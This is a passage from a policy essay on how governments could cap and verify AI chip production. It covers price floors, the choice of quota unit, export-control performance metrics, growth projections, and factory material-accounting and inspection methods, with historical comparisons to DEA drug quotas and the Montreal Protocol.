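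A floor based on the selling price would protect Nvidia better, but officials would have to decide what counts as the price of a chip. Nvidia sells complete racks with processors, networking equipment, software and support. Suppose the law sets a minimum of $30,000 for a processor that would otherwise sell for $25,000. Nvidia could charge $30,000 for it and take $5,000 off the networking equipment sold with it. To stop this, a regulator would have to set minimum prices for the equipment too, and eventually for software and repairs.

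Japan faced this problem in the 1960s, when it set minimum prices for transistor radios exported to the United States. Manufacturers in Hong Kong bought Japanese transistors and built radios that sold for $6 less than Japanese ones, so MITI restricted transistor exports to Hong Kong. A price floor that covered only finished AI servers or only separate chips could similarly push sales towards the other.

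Some AI chips, such as the TPUs that Google keeps for its own data centres, have no selling price. The 1986 agreement partly dealt with this problem by applying the floor to the first sale to an unrelated American buyer. GAO pointed out that the floor couldn't apply to chips that a Japanese electronics company used in its own products.

The alternative is to set a minimum hourly rent for chips. Several companies, including Silicon Data and Ornn, now publish indices of H100 rental prices. A rental floor would mainly protect cloud companies, and chipmakers would benefit only if those companies then bought more chips or paid more for them. But the floor would cover chips that companies already own as well as new ones.

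The indices aren't yet reliable enough to base a legal minimum price on. BCG found that they can give significantly different prices for the same chip on the same day, because their providers collect and adjust data differently. Large customers negotiate discounts that nobody reports, so published prices rarely match what they pay. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a market in which a customer explains what it needs and a supplier quotes a price for that job. The customer may want uninterrupted use, or accept older chips for more hours.

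These differences make discounts easy to hide. If the minimum rent is $2.50 an hour, a cloud company can charge $2.50 and give the customer one free hour for every five it buys, which lowers the real price to about $2.08 an hour. It could instead offer free data storage, help with software or priority access to the next generation of chips. Honest companies make such offers too, so an inspector would have to judge whether each one was a disguised discount.

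Even with perfect information, officials would struggle to choose the right price floor. BCG reports that an H100 rented for around $8 an hour at its peak in early 2024, $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 in April 2026. A floor of about $4, half the 2024 peak, would have seemed cautious when it was set but would have been about double the market price by late 2025. If officials had then lowered it to $1.96, it would have been well below the market price by April 2026.

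New chips arrive about every two years and do more work per hour. Suppose a new chip does three times as much work as an H100 and rents for $4.50 an hour. Nobody with a choice should then pay more than $1.50 for an H100, so a $2 floor would leave working H100s idle. This is roughly what happened to 256-kilobit memory chips in 1990. The government could instead set the floor by the amount of computing, at $2 per H100-equivalent hour. The new chip would then have to rent for at least $6, and customers would lose much of the benefit of better technology.

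A government that wanted to support chipmakers under a production cap could avoid most of this with the permit buyback described earlier, because it wouldn't need to know what anyone had paid for a chip.

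## What to count: chips, wafers, memory or computing power

Even with a permit buyback, officials would have to decide what one permit allows a company to make. If each permit covered one chip, a fixed number of permits would still let computing power grow, because designers make chips faster every year. Farmers under acreage limits similarly grew more on each acre. Officials could instead count wafers, memory stacks, the rated performance of finished chips or the arithmetic that chips do.

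| Unit | What officials would measure | Who has the figures | How companies could get more from a quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Finished processors | Chip designers and packaging firms | Make each chip larger and faster |
| Wafers | Wafers that carry AI chips | TSMC, Samsung and Intel | Use denser designs and reduce defects |
| Memory stacks | HBM stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Build taller stacks and do more arithmetic with each |
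| Rated performance | The fastest rate at which all the chips could do arithmetic | Chip designers and testing laboratories | Understate ratings and improve features that the rating leaves out |
| FLOP used | Arithmetic that chips actually do | Cloud companies and AI developers | Use better algorithms and conceal work |

### Chips, wafers and memory stacks

Chips are the simplest unit to explain, but officials would have to define what counts as one chip. A Blackwell package holds two large processor dies, so it could count as one chip or two. If each package counted as one, designers would try to fit more dies into each package. Manufacturers would also stop making weaker chips, since a weak chip would use as much quota as a strong one.

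TSMC knows how many wafers it processes, but its advanced production lines make phone processors as well as AI chips. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that AI chips will take about 60 per cent of the wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. A cap on all those wafers would hurt Apple and Qualcomm, so officials would probably count only those that carry AI chips. They would also have to include TSMC's older 4- and 5-nanometre lines, because the generations share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools and TSMC regularly moves capacity between them.

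Chip output could grow even under a strict wafer cap. Suppose a wafer has space for 60 dies and 70 per cent of them work. If the manufacturer raises that share to 80 per cent, it gets 48 good dies instead of 42, or 14 per cent more from the same quota.

A cap on memory would be easy to divide, because only three firms make HBM in volume. But some stacks contain eight memory dies and others twelve, so a firm with a quota of stacks would build the twelve-die kind and deliver 50% more memory. Officials could avoid this by counting dies or gigabytes.

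Regulators would find it harder to stop designers from getting more computing power out of the same amount of memory. Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 330 trillion per stack. The newer B200 has eight stacks and can do about 4,500 trillion, or 560 trillion per stack. A company that used its memory quota for B200s instead of H200s would get 70 per cent more computing power. By the institute's figures, Microsoft's Maia 200 gets about 2.6 times as much from each stack as the H200. Designers could also switch to the slower memory used in graphics cards, which a cap on HBM wouldn't cover.

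### Rated performance and FLOP used

The American government already has a unit for computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the agency that runs export controls, defines Total Processing Performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip could do per second. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, officials use whichever gives the highest TPP.

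The H200's rating of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second already includes multiplications and additions as separate operations, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The B200's is 36,000. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from getting a higher rating just because it works with shorter numbers. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits has a TPP of 16,000 at both lengths.

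H100-equivalents are a similar unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates them by dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit precision by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from these theoretical speeds.

Officials have already set quotas in TPP. In early 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let an eligible foreign buyer receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million, equal to about 1,700 H200s, each year without a licence. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened H200 sales to China but limited the total TPP of each product sent there to half the total shipped to American customers. Since both totals are for the same product,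 officials would get the same result by counting chips.

It's hard for outsiders to work out how many chips that limit allows. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) puts the figure at 850,000 H200s, and the Institute for Progress puts it at about 787,500. Both used Epoch AI's sales estimates, but CNAS assumed that American customers had received 85 per cent of the chips, while the institute assumed 75 per cent. Epoch AI says most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, so a regulator would need the companies' own records.

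Enforcing a performance cap would also require checking chips' ratings. The 2023 rule uses the highest speed that a manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. This works well enough while companies want to impress customers, but under a cap they would want to claim less. A company could also disable part of a chip, sell it with a low rating and let the buyer unlock the rest. The 2026 rule deals with false ratings by requiring an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment.

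TPP and H100-equivalents don't measure how much a chip is used. An H200 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in a year. In that time, forty of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a training run. At half that speed, it would take eighty. A regulator concerned about dangerous training runs might therefore prefer to count FLOP used.

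TSMC doesn't know how much work its chips will do after shipping, so governments couldn't enforce a limit on FLOP (the number of operations chips perform) at the factory. They would need usage records from cloud companies and developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of chip use for only five leading developers. It keeps these separate from its figures on chip ownership because the owner and the user are often different companies.

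### Designing chips to fit the rules

Nvidia has redesigned its chips several times to fit American export limits. One of the tests in the first rules, in 2022, was whether a chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*). Nvidia's A100 reached that speed, so the company reduced it to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800, with little else changed. It then made the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanged data at roughly half the original's speed (Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800*). Chinese developers trained AI models on the H800 without significant problems, according to Tom's Hardware.

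In 2023 the government changed the test to require a licence for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they also had a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine to get around a limit on each chip. Under the full set of thresholds, a data-centre chip with a TPP just below 2,400 avoided the licence requirement only if its density was below 3.2, so it needed at least 750 square millimetres of silicon.

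Nvidia responded by disabling parts of existing dies. The resulting chips, the H20, L20 and L2, sit right at the limits, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Yet SemiAnalysis found that the H20 was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. That work depends heavily on how fast data arrives from memory, which TPP doesn't measure.

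The 2026 rule therefore adds a limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Chips qualify for the easier licensing policy only if their TPP is below 21,000 and their bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A production cap could combine the two by counting each chip as

u = max(TPP / 21,000, bandwidth / 6,500)

This formula takes the larger of the two results, so a chip with a TPP of 4,200 and a bandwidth of 5,200 would use 0.8 units of quota instead of 0.2. Designers would then presumably improve something the formula leaves out, such as the links between chips.

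John Moolenaar (2025), chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has proposed using four measures together: total processing performance (TPP), performance density, bandwidth and the speed of links between chips. He would let American companies sell China only chips slightly better than the best it can make in large numbers, so the threshold would rise with China's technology. He would also limit China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's, to prevent what he calls "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

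Buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* counted over 1.3 million H20s awaiting export to China, which together could do about as much arithmetic as 200,000 H200s. The Institute also objects that the B30A, a proposed chip for China, has half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at half the price, so a buyer could match one B300 by ordering two B30As.

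A production cap that counted total TPP would remove that loophole, but it would still need a lower threshold so that officials didn't have to count the chips in every phone. The 2023 rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. Under a cap, the same exemption would tempt companies to sell AI chips as gaming cards. A low threshold with no exemption based on marketing would be safer, though it would bring more ordinary computers under the cap.

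Any formula will also become outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a unit based on millions of theoretical operations a second with one based on trillions of FLOP a second, after the countries in an export-control group agreed to the change. Members of a chip treaty would find it harder to agree on such a change, because each new formula would make some companies' quotas worth more and others' worth less.

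### When different chips need the same parts

If a cap covers only the most powerful chips, manufacturers can use the parts they save to make other chips. The Institute for Progress examined a similar trade-off because the 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't take factory capacity away from American customers.

The H200 and B200 use the same type of memory stack. Making 100,000 H200s takes 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s. Together, those B200s would have about 1.7 times the computing power of the 100,000 H200s, so by this estimate the United States loses more computing power than China gains.

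The institute presents 75,000 as a maximum because it assumes that memory makers can't produce more of these stacks and that all the spare ones would go into B200s. If a shortage of wafers or packaging prevented Nvidia from making more B200s, the H200s would displace fewer of them. The United States loses more than China gains only if at least 59 per cent of the memory would otherwise have gone into B200s.

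Some evidence suggests that the trade-off is real. Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026, then reportedly moved capacity to its Vera Rubin chips while it waited for Chinese approval. CNAS also doubts that exporters could honestly certify that they weren't diverting capacity when the main suppliers had already sold everything they could make.

Suppose that a government caps B200s but not H200s, and that Nvidia makes 75,000 fewer B200s as a result. If Nvidia uses all the spare memory to make H200s, they replace 59 per cent of the lost computing power. Buyers would probably order H200s if they couldn't get anything better. They had mostly stopped ordering them by late 2025, but the typical price of renting one rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour that year. A cap should therefore cover every chip that uses the same scarce parts.

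### Three years under each cap

An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips of equal performance and makes 8 million more a year, and none wear out. New chips perform 40 per cent better each year. If S is the starting stock, N is the yearly production and g is the yearly improvement factor, a cap on the number of chips multiplies total compute over three years by

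(S + N(g + g² + g³)) / S

If the computing power added each year grows by a factor of 1.4 (g = 1.4), total compute grows by a factor of about 3.4. A performance cap holds the yearly addition at the equivalent of 8 million original chips (g = 1), and total compute grows by a factor of 2.2. If production stops, total compute stays the same.

These assumptions understate how fast the industry has been growing. The world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents by 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled during 2025, which would mean companies added about 10 million H100-equivalents that year.

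Epoch AI doesn't appear to publish a figure for improvement per chip, but roughly 40 per cent a year seems reasonable, because the B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as the H100 and reached customers a little over two years later. Part of that gain came from joining two large dies in one package, so progress per die was slower.

The table gives the results for both sets of figures, with production capped at the previous year's level. The last two columns assume that algorithms also become three times as efficient each year.

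| Policy | Compute after three years, invented figures | Compute after three years, Epoch AI's figures | With better algorithms, invented figures | With better algorithms, Epoch AI's figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new chips | 1 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| Performance cap | 2.2 | 3.0 | 59 | 81 |
| Cap on number of chips | 3.4 | 5.1 | 93 | 137 |

Without a cap, compute would grow much more. Epoch AI estimates that companies added 2.7 times as much in 2025 as in 2024. If that continued, total compute would grow about 21-fold in three years. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, reports that compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow 36-fold in three years. Shortages of memory and power could easily keep growth below either figure, but even the looser cap would make a large difference.

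The starting date matters more than the unit. A cap on the number of chips that began at the end of 2025 would allow about 76 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. If governments instead waited a year, during which the stock tripled again, and then imposed a performance cap at the 2026 level, the total would be about 105 million, even though the performance cap is stricter.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because the industry has grown so fast that old chips make up little of the stock. Under a cap, they would make up more of it. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. If every chip lasted exactly four, the multiples for compute alone would fall to about 0.7 with no new chips, 2.7 with the performance cap and 4.7 with the cap on the number of chips. But owners would probably keep scarce chips for longer. Google executives have said that the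 company's eight-year-old AI chips are still fully in use.

Under a performance cap, the stock of computing power would stop growing once retirements matched additions. If 10 million H100-equivalents were added each year and each chip lasted four years, the stock would level off at 40 million. Under a cap on the number of chips, the stock would keep growing by 40 per cent a year for as long as designers kept improving chips at that rate.

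### Would algorithms improve more slowly?

When an algorithm becomes three times as efficient, a developer can get the same result with a third of the computation, or do three times as much with the same chips. If efficiency kept tripling every year under a cap, each chip could do 27 times as much after three years. Even if chip production stopped completely, developers would then have more effective compute than they would get from today's algorithms and three years of uncapped production, which would multiply computing power by 21 on the lower forecast.

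People disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and they often have to test an idea in a large model to know whether it works. With fewer chips, they could test fewer ideas. AI companies also use AI systems to help with research, and those systems need chips too. Some people therefore expect a cap to slow both hardware and algorithms.

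On the other hand, expensive chips would give developers a stronger reason to use them well. Many good ideas need little computation to discover, and a company could move chips from serving customers to research. So a cap on production might barely affect the rate of discovery during the cap's first few years.

The available evidence doesn't settle this. Algorithms have improved quickly in recent years, but developers' compute was growing quickly too. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nobody has seen what happens to the whole field when compute stops growing. The closest test is in China, where developers have made efficient models despite export controls. But CNAS reports that these developers call the chip shortage the critical bottleneck to their progress. They could also learn from research in countries with more chips.

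Progress would probably slow but not stop. Suppose efficiency improved by a factor of 1.73 a year instead of 3, so that two years under the cap brought as much progress as one year did before. Over three years, effective compute would grow about 5 times with no new chips, 16 times with the performance cap and 26 times with the cap on chip numbers. Each figure is about a fifth of the one in the table. A government's estimate of what a cap can achieve therefore depends more on how much progress slows than on whether the cap counts chips or performance.

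### Lifting the cap

Some people fear an overhang, in which a cap would only postpone the growth in computing power and then release it all at once. A production cap would let far fewer chips accumulate than a limit on training alone, but growth could still speed up when the cap ended.

Suppose governments lift a performance cap after three years, when the stock is 45 million H100-equivalents. By then, chips are almost four times as powerful as in 2025. If factories can make as many chips as in 2025, they add about 38 million H100-equivalents in the first year, and the stock grows by a factor of 1.9, which is fast but slower than in 2025. To triple the stock in a year, companies would need enough factories to make more than twice as many chips as in 2025. They might well build those factories if they knew when the cap would end.

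If the cap counted only finished chips, a company could stockpile dies and memory and assemble them as soon as the cap ended. According to *The H20 Problem*, Huawei stockpiled both before American controls took effect. Governments could prevent this by limiting memory production as well. They could also use memory figures to check the number of chips that companies reported.

A cap that rises on a fixed schedule would reduce the jump. If yearly additions were allowed to double every 18 months, total compute would grow about 6.4 times in three years, based on Epoch AI's figures. Some people would go further and let AI compute grow slightly faster than computing in general, because they fear that a permanent gap between the two would make it easy for someone to gather ordinary computers and overtake everyone who followed the rules. Others would accept the gap because they think catching a few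 rule-breakers is easier than making powerful AI safe in a hurry.

A performance cap that rose by 40 per cent a year would allow as much growth as the cap on chip numbers in the table. But with a performance cap, governments would know the total in advance, and it wouldn't rise if designers improved their chips faster than expected.

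## Checking what the factories make

Whichever unit a cap uses, inspectors have to find out how many chips of each type the factories made. A company that exceeded its quota would have a reason to report too few, so inspectors would compare its report with its suppliers' and customers' records and with what they could count themselves.

Nuclear inspectors already do this with uranium and plutonium, and they call it material accounting. For each plant they work out

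U = (A + I) − (O + W + B)

The amount that nobody can account for is U = A + I − O − W − B, where A is the stock at the start of the period, I is what came in, O is what went out, W is waste and B is the stock at the end. Suppose a packaging plant starts the month with 10,000 processors and receives another 100,000. It ships 96,000 in finished units, scraps 2,000 and has 11,500 left, so 500 are missing. Somebody may have miscounted, broken or stolen them.

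### From blank wafer to serial number

Inspectors would probably start with capacity. Each factory would declare its machines and how many wafers they can process in a month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests registering the main factories with a central verifier, then checking their declarations through inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. Capacity sets an upper limit on output, but it doesn't show how much of that output is AI chips, since TSMC's lines also make phone processors.

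The next figure is wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production. Modern factories track each batch through hundreds of steps so that engineers can find which machine caused a defect. A company could keep a second, false set of records, but it would also have to explain why it bought more blank wafers than those records showed. Each chip design also needs its own photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. Once inspectors knew which masks belonged to an AI chip, they could check how many wafers the factory had exposed with them.

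Machines then test the dies and record which ones work. At the packaging plant, inspectors could compare the number of finished units with the memory makers' delivery records. Each finished chip would be entered in a registry before it left the plant. A printed serial number isn't enough, because someone could put the same number on two chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer an identity that is hard to copy, such as a secret cryptographic key inside the chip or a physical "fingerprint" from tiny variations in manufacturing.

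| Stage | What the factory records | Who else has a record | Innocent reasons for a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wafer starts | Batches that enter production | Suppliers of blank wafers and photomasks | Test wafers and unused stock |
| Wafer testing | Working and faulty dies | The chip's designer | Partly faulty dies sold as weaker chips |
| Packaging | Finished and failed units | Memory makers | Breakage and spare memory stacks |
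| Shipment | Serial numbers | Server makers and data-centre owners | Returns and replacements |

Timing would also cause mismatches. A wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced factory, and packaging and testing take more time. Suppose a factory increases its wafer starts by 20 per cent every quarter. If inspectors compare the wafers started in one quarter with the chips finished in the same quarter, a sixth of the chips will seem to be missing. Inspectors would have to follow particular batches instead.

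### How many chips could a factory hide?

The easiest figure to falsify is probably the yield, the share of processors that work. Outsiders rarely know it, and it changes as the staff fix problems. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers a year, each with room for 60 large processors, or 6 million in total. If it reports a yield of 70 per cent when the true yield is 75 per cent, it declares 4.2 million working processors but has made 4.5 million, and can hide 300,000.

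Inspectors could test a random sample of the rejects. The factory claims to have 1.8 million, and if it has left the hidden processors among them, one reject in six will work. Testing 25 would give inspectors a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. If the factory has already removed the working processors, there will be 300,000 fewer rejects than it claims. A die of this size weighs about 1.5 grams, so the scrap would be roughly 450 kilograms too light.

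This works only if the factory keeps its rejects until inspectors have seen them. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would similarly count broken and defective AI chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

Memory provides another check. If each processor needs six stacks, 4.2 million processors need 25.2 million, and the hidden 300,000 would need another 1.8 million. Suppose inspectors can account for memory deliveries to within 1 per cent. About 252,000 stacks could then go missing without anyone noticing, enough for 42,000 chips. If inspectors can also count finished units at the packaging plant to within half a per cent, only 21,000 could slip through there. A finished chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the largest number that a company could hide is

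H = min(C × c, M × m / 6, P × p)

C, M and P are the numbers of candidate processors, memory stacks and finished units, and c, m and p are the uncertainties in those counts. In the example, the three results are 300,000, 42,000 and 21,000, and H is the smallest of them, 21,000.

The calculation assumes that the three counts are independent, but often they wouldn't be. TSMC both makes and packages processors, so it could falsify both figures. If it had a secret packaging line elsewhere, inspectors would learn nothing from the packaging count, although the memory limit of 42,000 would still hold. Memory makers have uncertain yields too, so one could hide stacks the same way TSMC could hide processors. The two companies would then have to cheat by matching amounts, which is harder than one company cheating alone but easy enough if their government tells them to. Samsung makes processors and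 memory and does its own packaging, so inspectors there would have to rely more on their own counts.

A company could also store processors without packaging them and finish the chips years later. The memory and packaging counts would not reveal this, so the scrap check is more important than it first seems.

Production accounts could work quite well for enforcing a cap on the growth of the world's computing power, but they couldn't rule out a secret training project. An error of 21,000 chips is only half a per cent of the factory's output, so it would hardly affect that growth. But forty H200s could reach the proposed treaty's limit on training runs in a year, and 21,000 is more than 500 times that many.

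### Telling AI chips from other chips

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gate of a former missile factory around the clock, weigh vehicles big enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of them. They didn't have to go inside, because a missile is large and has a known shape. Scher and colleagues admit that chips are harder to check, since nobody can tell what a chip does by looking at the outside.

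They think inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in AI. But they say no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their treaty avoids this problem for data centres by counting the total computing power of a group of chips, whatever the chips are for. A production cap can't do that, because the manufacturer has to know whether a chip counts before making it. The treaty leaves the exact definition to an unwritten annex.

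Chip factories could help because they see much of each customer's design. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that monitors could estimate a chip's performance from its design, or have an independent laboratory take a finished chip apart. To disguise an AI chip as a phone processor, a company would therefore have to deceive TSMC as well as the monitors, or get TSMC's help.

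A simple test could still miss new designs. Cerebras, an American company, makes a single AI processor from a whole wafer and puts the memory on the same silicon. An inspector who looked only for high-bandwidth memory would overlook it, and one who expected 60 candidate chips from each wafer would find only one. The definition would need regular revision, and every revision would bring some companies under the cap for the first time.

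Chips that companies design for themselves are easier to cover with a supply cap than with a price floor. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all have AI chips that they use mostly in their own data centres, so sales figures would miss many of them. But Google still needs an outside factory to make its TPUs and the usual memory firms to supply their memory, and inspectors would count the chips there. The cap would need a rule about whose quota such chips use, because Google has often ordered its TPUs through Broadcom, which helps design them. The simplest rule would probably be that TSMC can't start any AI wafers until the chips' final owner has assigned quota to them.

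A company that controls most of its own supply chain would be harder to check. Huawei designs AI chips, rents them out through its own cloud service and has close ties to Chinese chip factories. If it also uses Chinese memory, most of the records inspectors want to compare will come from companies that answer to the same government.

### Trade secrets

TSMC would be very reluctant to publish its yields, because competitors could work out its costs from them and customers would use them to bargain for lower prices. Nvidia, AMD and Google all send TSMC designs that they want to keep from one another. The US government also uses export controls to try to keep advanced manufacturing methods out of China, and Chinese inspectors who could walk around TSMC's Arizona plant might learn some of them.

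*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an ideal check as one that proves compliance while both sides keep their most important secrets. The initiative's researchers have since studied chip factories in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which recommends neutral outside verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect privacy. That study is about attacks on chips during manufacture, such as adding a hidden flaw, but neutral verifiers could also count chips. TSMC could show them its yields, and they would tell governments only whether the totals agreed.

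Scher and Thiergart also describe cryptographic escrow, in which a company hands over an encrypted copy of all its records at the start and later unlocks only the parts that inspectors ask for. It can't alter the rest in the meantime, because inspectors already have the encrypted copy. If a factory has falsified 5 per cent of its batch records and inspectors ask for 60 at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one false record. They would still need to compare it with the wafers or chips from that batch to see that it was false.

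Inspectors should also give each memory maker only its own figures, so that the three firms can't use each other's figures to coordinate output, as Japanese chipmakers may have done after 1986.

### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of about a hundred methods of checking compliance with AI agreements. A "high" rating means "the world basically knows how to do this". A "medium" rating means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year. They also estimate how long each method would take to design and put into use.

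| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspecting and continuously monitoring chip factories | High | Less than a year |
| Registering who owns each chip and where it is | High | Less than a year |
| Using intelligence agencies to look for unregistered factories | High | Less than a year |
| Giving each chip an identity that is hard to copy | High | 1–3 years |
| Tracking raw materials and component parts | Medium | 1–3 years |

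These ratings are optimistic because Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in most of the estimates, and they aren't sure that raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. Carrying out many of the methods would take thousands of people, though Scher and Thiergart don't say how many would work at chip factories.

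Their overall finding is less encouraging than the table, because they say the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first. Many of those methods check what chips do once they are running, which is also the main subject of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Counting chips at a factory is more like ordinary auditing. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three of TSMC's plants can make most of them.

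Governments already keep inspectors in private businesses. The American nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide. It also publishes advice on designing plants that are easy to inspect. TSMC could follow similar advice in the factories it is building now, which would probably be cheaper than changing them later.

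Koopmanschap and Barten reach the most favourable conclusion. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into controlling new chips, finding hidden ones and preventing misuse of those already under control. They expect controlling new chips to be feasible today because so few companies make the essential parts. Over time, it also gets harder more slowly than finding hidden chips does. As algorithms improve, a dangerous project will need fewer chips and can fit into a smaller building, but each new chip still has to come from one of the same factories.

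They are confident partly because production could be halted if monitoring fails, and a halt is much easier to check than a quota. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests confirming a factory's closure with satellite images and electricity readings. Neither would help much in determining whether a working factory had made 4.2 million chips or 4.5 million. The same study lists inspections as a way to enforce a maximum number of chips, but doesn't say how accurate the count would be.

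Koopmanschap and Barten also don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The eight proposals they compare give this problem little attention. Six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include factory inspections as a separate measure, and neither of the two that propose a production cap includes such inspections.

### Secret factories

A government that expected inspectors at its known factories might build another one in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible today for the most advanced AI chips and will probably remain so for several years. The factory would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, each about the size of a bus and shipped in dozens of containers. ASML knows where it has installed every one, and the machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. Scher and Thiergart suggest that several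 countries could send drones to follow each machine to the customer.

A secret factory would also need experienced people. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to advanced AI development, chip design or manufacturing, so intelligence agencies could notice if many of them changed jobs or disappeared from public life. Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers might be enough on its own to expose the factory, since hundreds of workers would know about it.

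China gives some reason for caution. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has produced fairly advanced processors with older lithography machines, which are far more common and harder to trace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secretive Chinese project had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and had not yet made a working chip. A government can apparently keep the development of such a machine quiet for a while, but mass production would be much harder to hide because of its deliveries, electricity use and thousands of workers.

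If the number of chips needed for a dangerous project keeps falling, a small, inefficient secret factory could eventually make enough of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a problem for inspectors before then, because a chip factory is larger and easier to find than the data centre its chips would fill.

### Drug quotas: an accurate count of too many pills

Al Ramiah and colleagues offer American drug quotas as a model, and those quotas rely on much the same accounting. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) divides its yearly limit for each controlled drug, such as oxycodone or amphetamine, into quotas, in grams, for the companies that make the active ingredient. A company that turns the ingredient into pills needs a separate quota to buy it. Buyers must use an official order form, and manufacturers and wholesalers report their sales to the DEA, which can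 compare the two sides of each transaction.

These records can be very detailed. When patients couldn't find enough medicine for attention deficit disorder in 2022 and 2023, many people blamed the quotas. The DEA replied that manufacturers had sold only about 70 per cent of the amphetamine they were allowed to sell in 2022, and could have made about a billion more doses. A chip regulator would need figures like these to tell whether a shortage came from the cap or from a company's own decisions.

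But the quotas did little to stop the opioid epidemic. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the DEA had let the oxycodone quota grow by more than 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were rising, and didn't reduce it substantially until 2017. Companies made the pills legally, and many of the pills reached addicted people through careless or corrupt doctors and pharmacies. The DEA counted the pills but set the limit too high, because it based quotas largely on expected medical demand, which included the prescriptions that were causing the harm. A chip regulator that based its cap on AI companies' orders would make the same mistake.

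As legal opioids became harder to get, many users turned to heroin and then to illegal fentanyl, which a few people can make in a small laboratory from ordinary chemicals. Production quotas could not limit what those laboratories made. AI chips are much better suited to a quota in this respect, at least while secret chip factories remain impractical.

### CFC-11: the factories nobody had declared

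The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A few large companies dominated the business, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Each government reports its country's production, imports and exports every year. Rich countries had to stop nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

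The treaty's fund also paid developing countries to close their factories, including $150 million for China's CFC producers. China gave each factory a shrinking quota, outside auditors checked the factories' output, and the last of them closed in 2007. This production cap with compensation seems to have worked at the declared factories.

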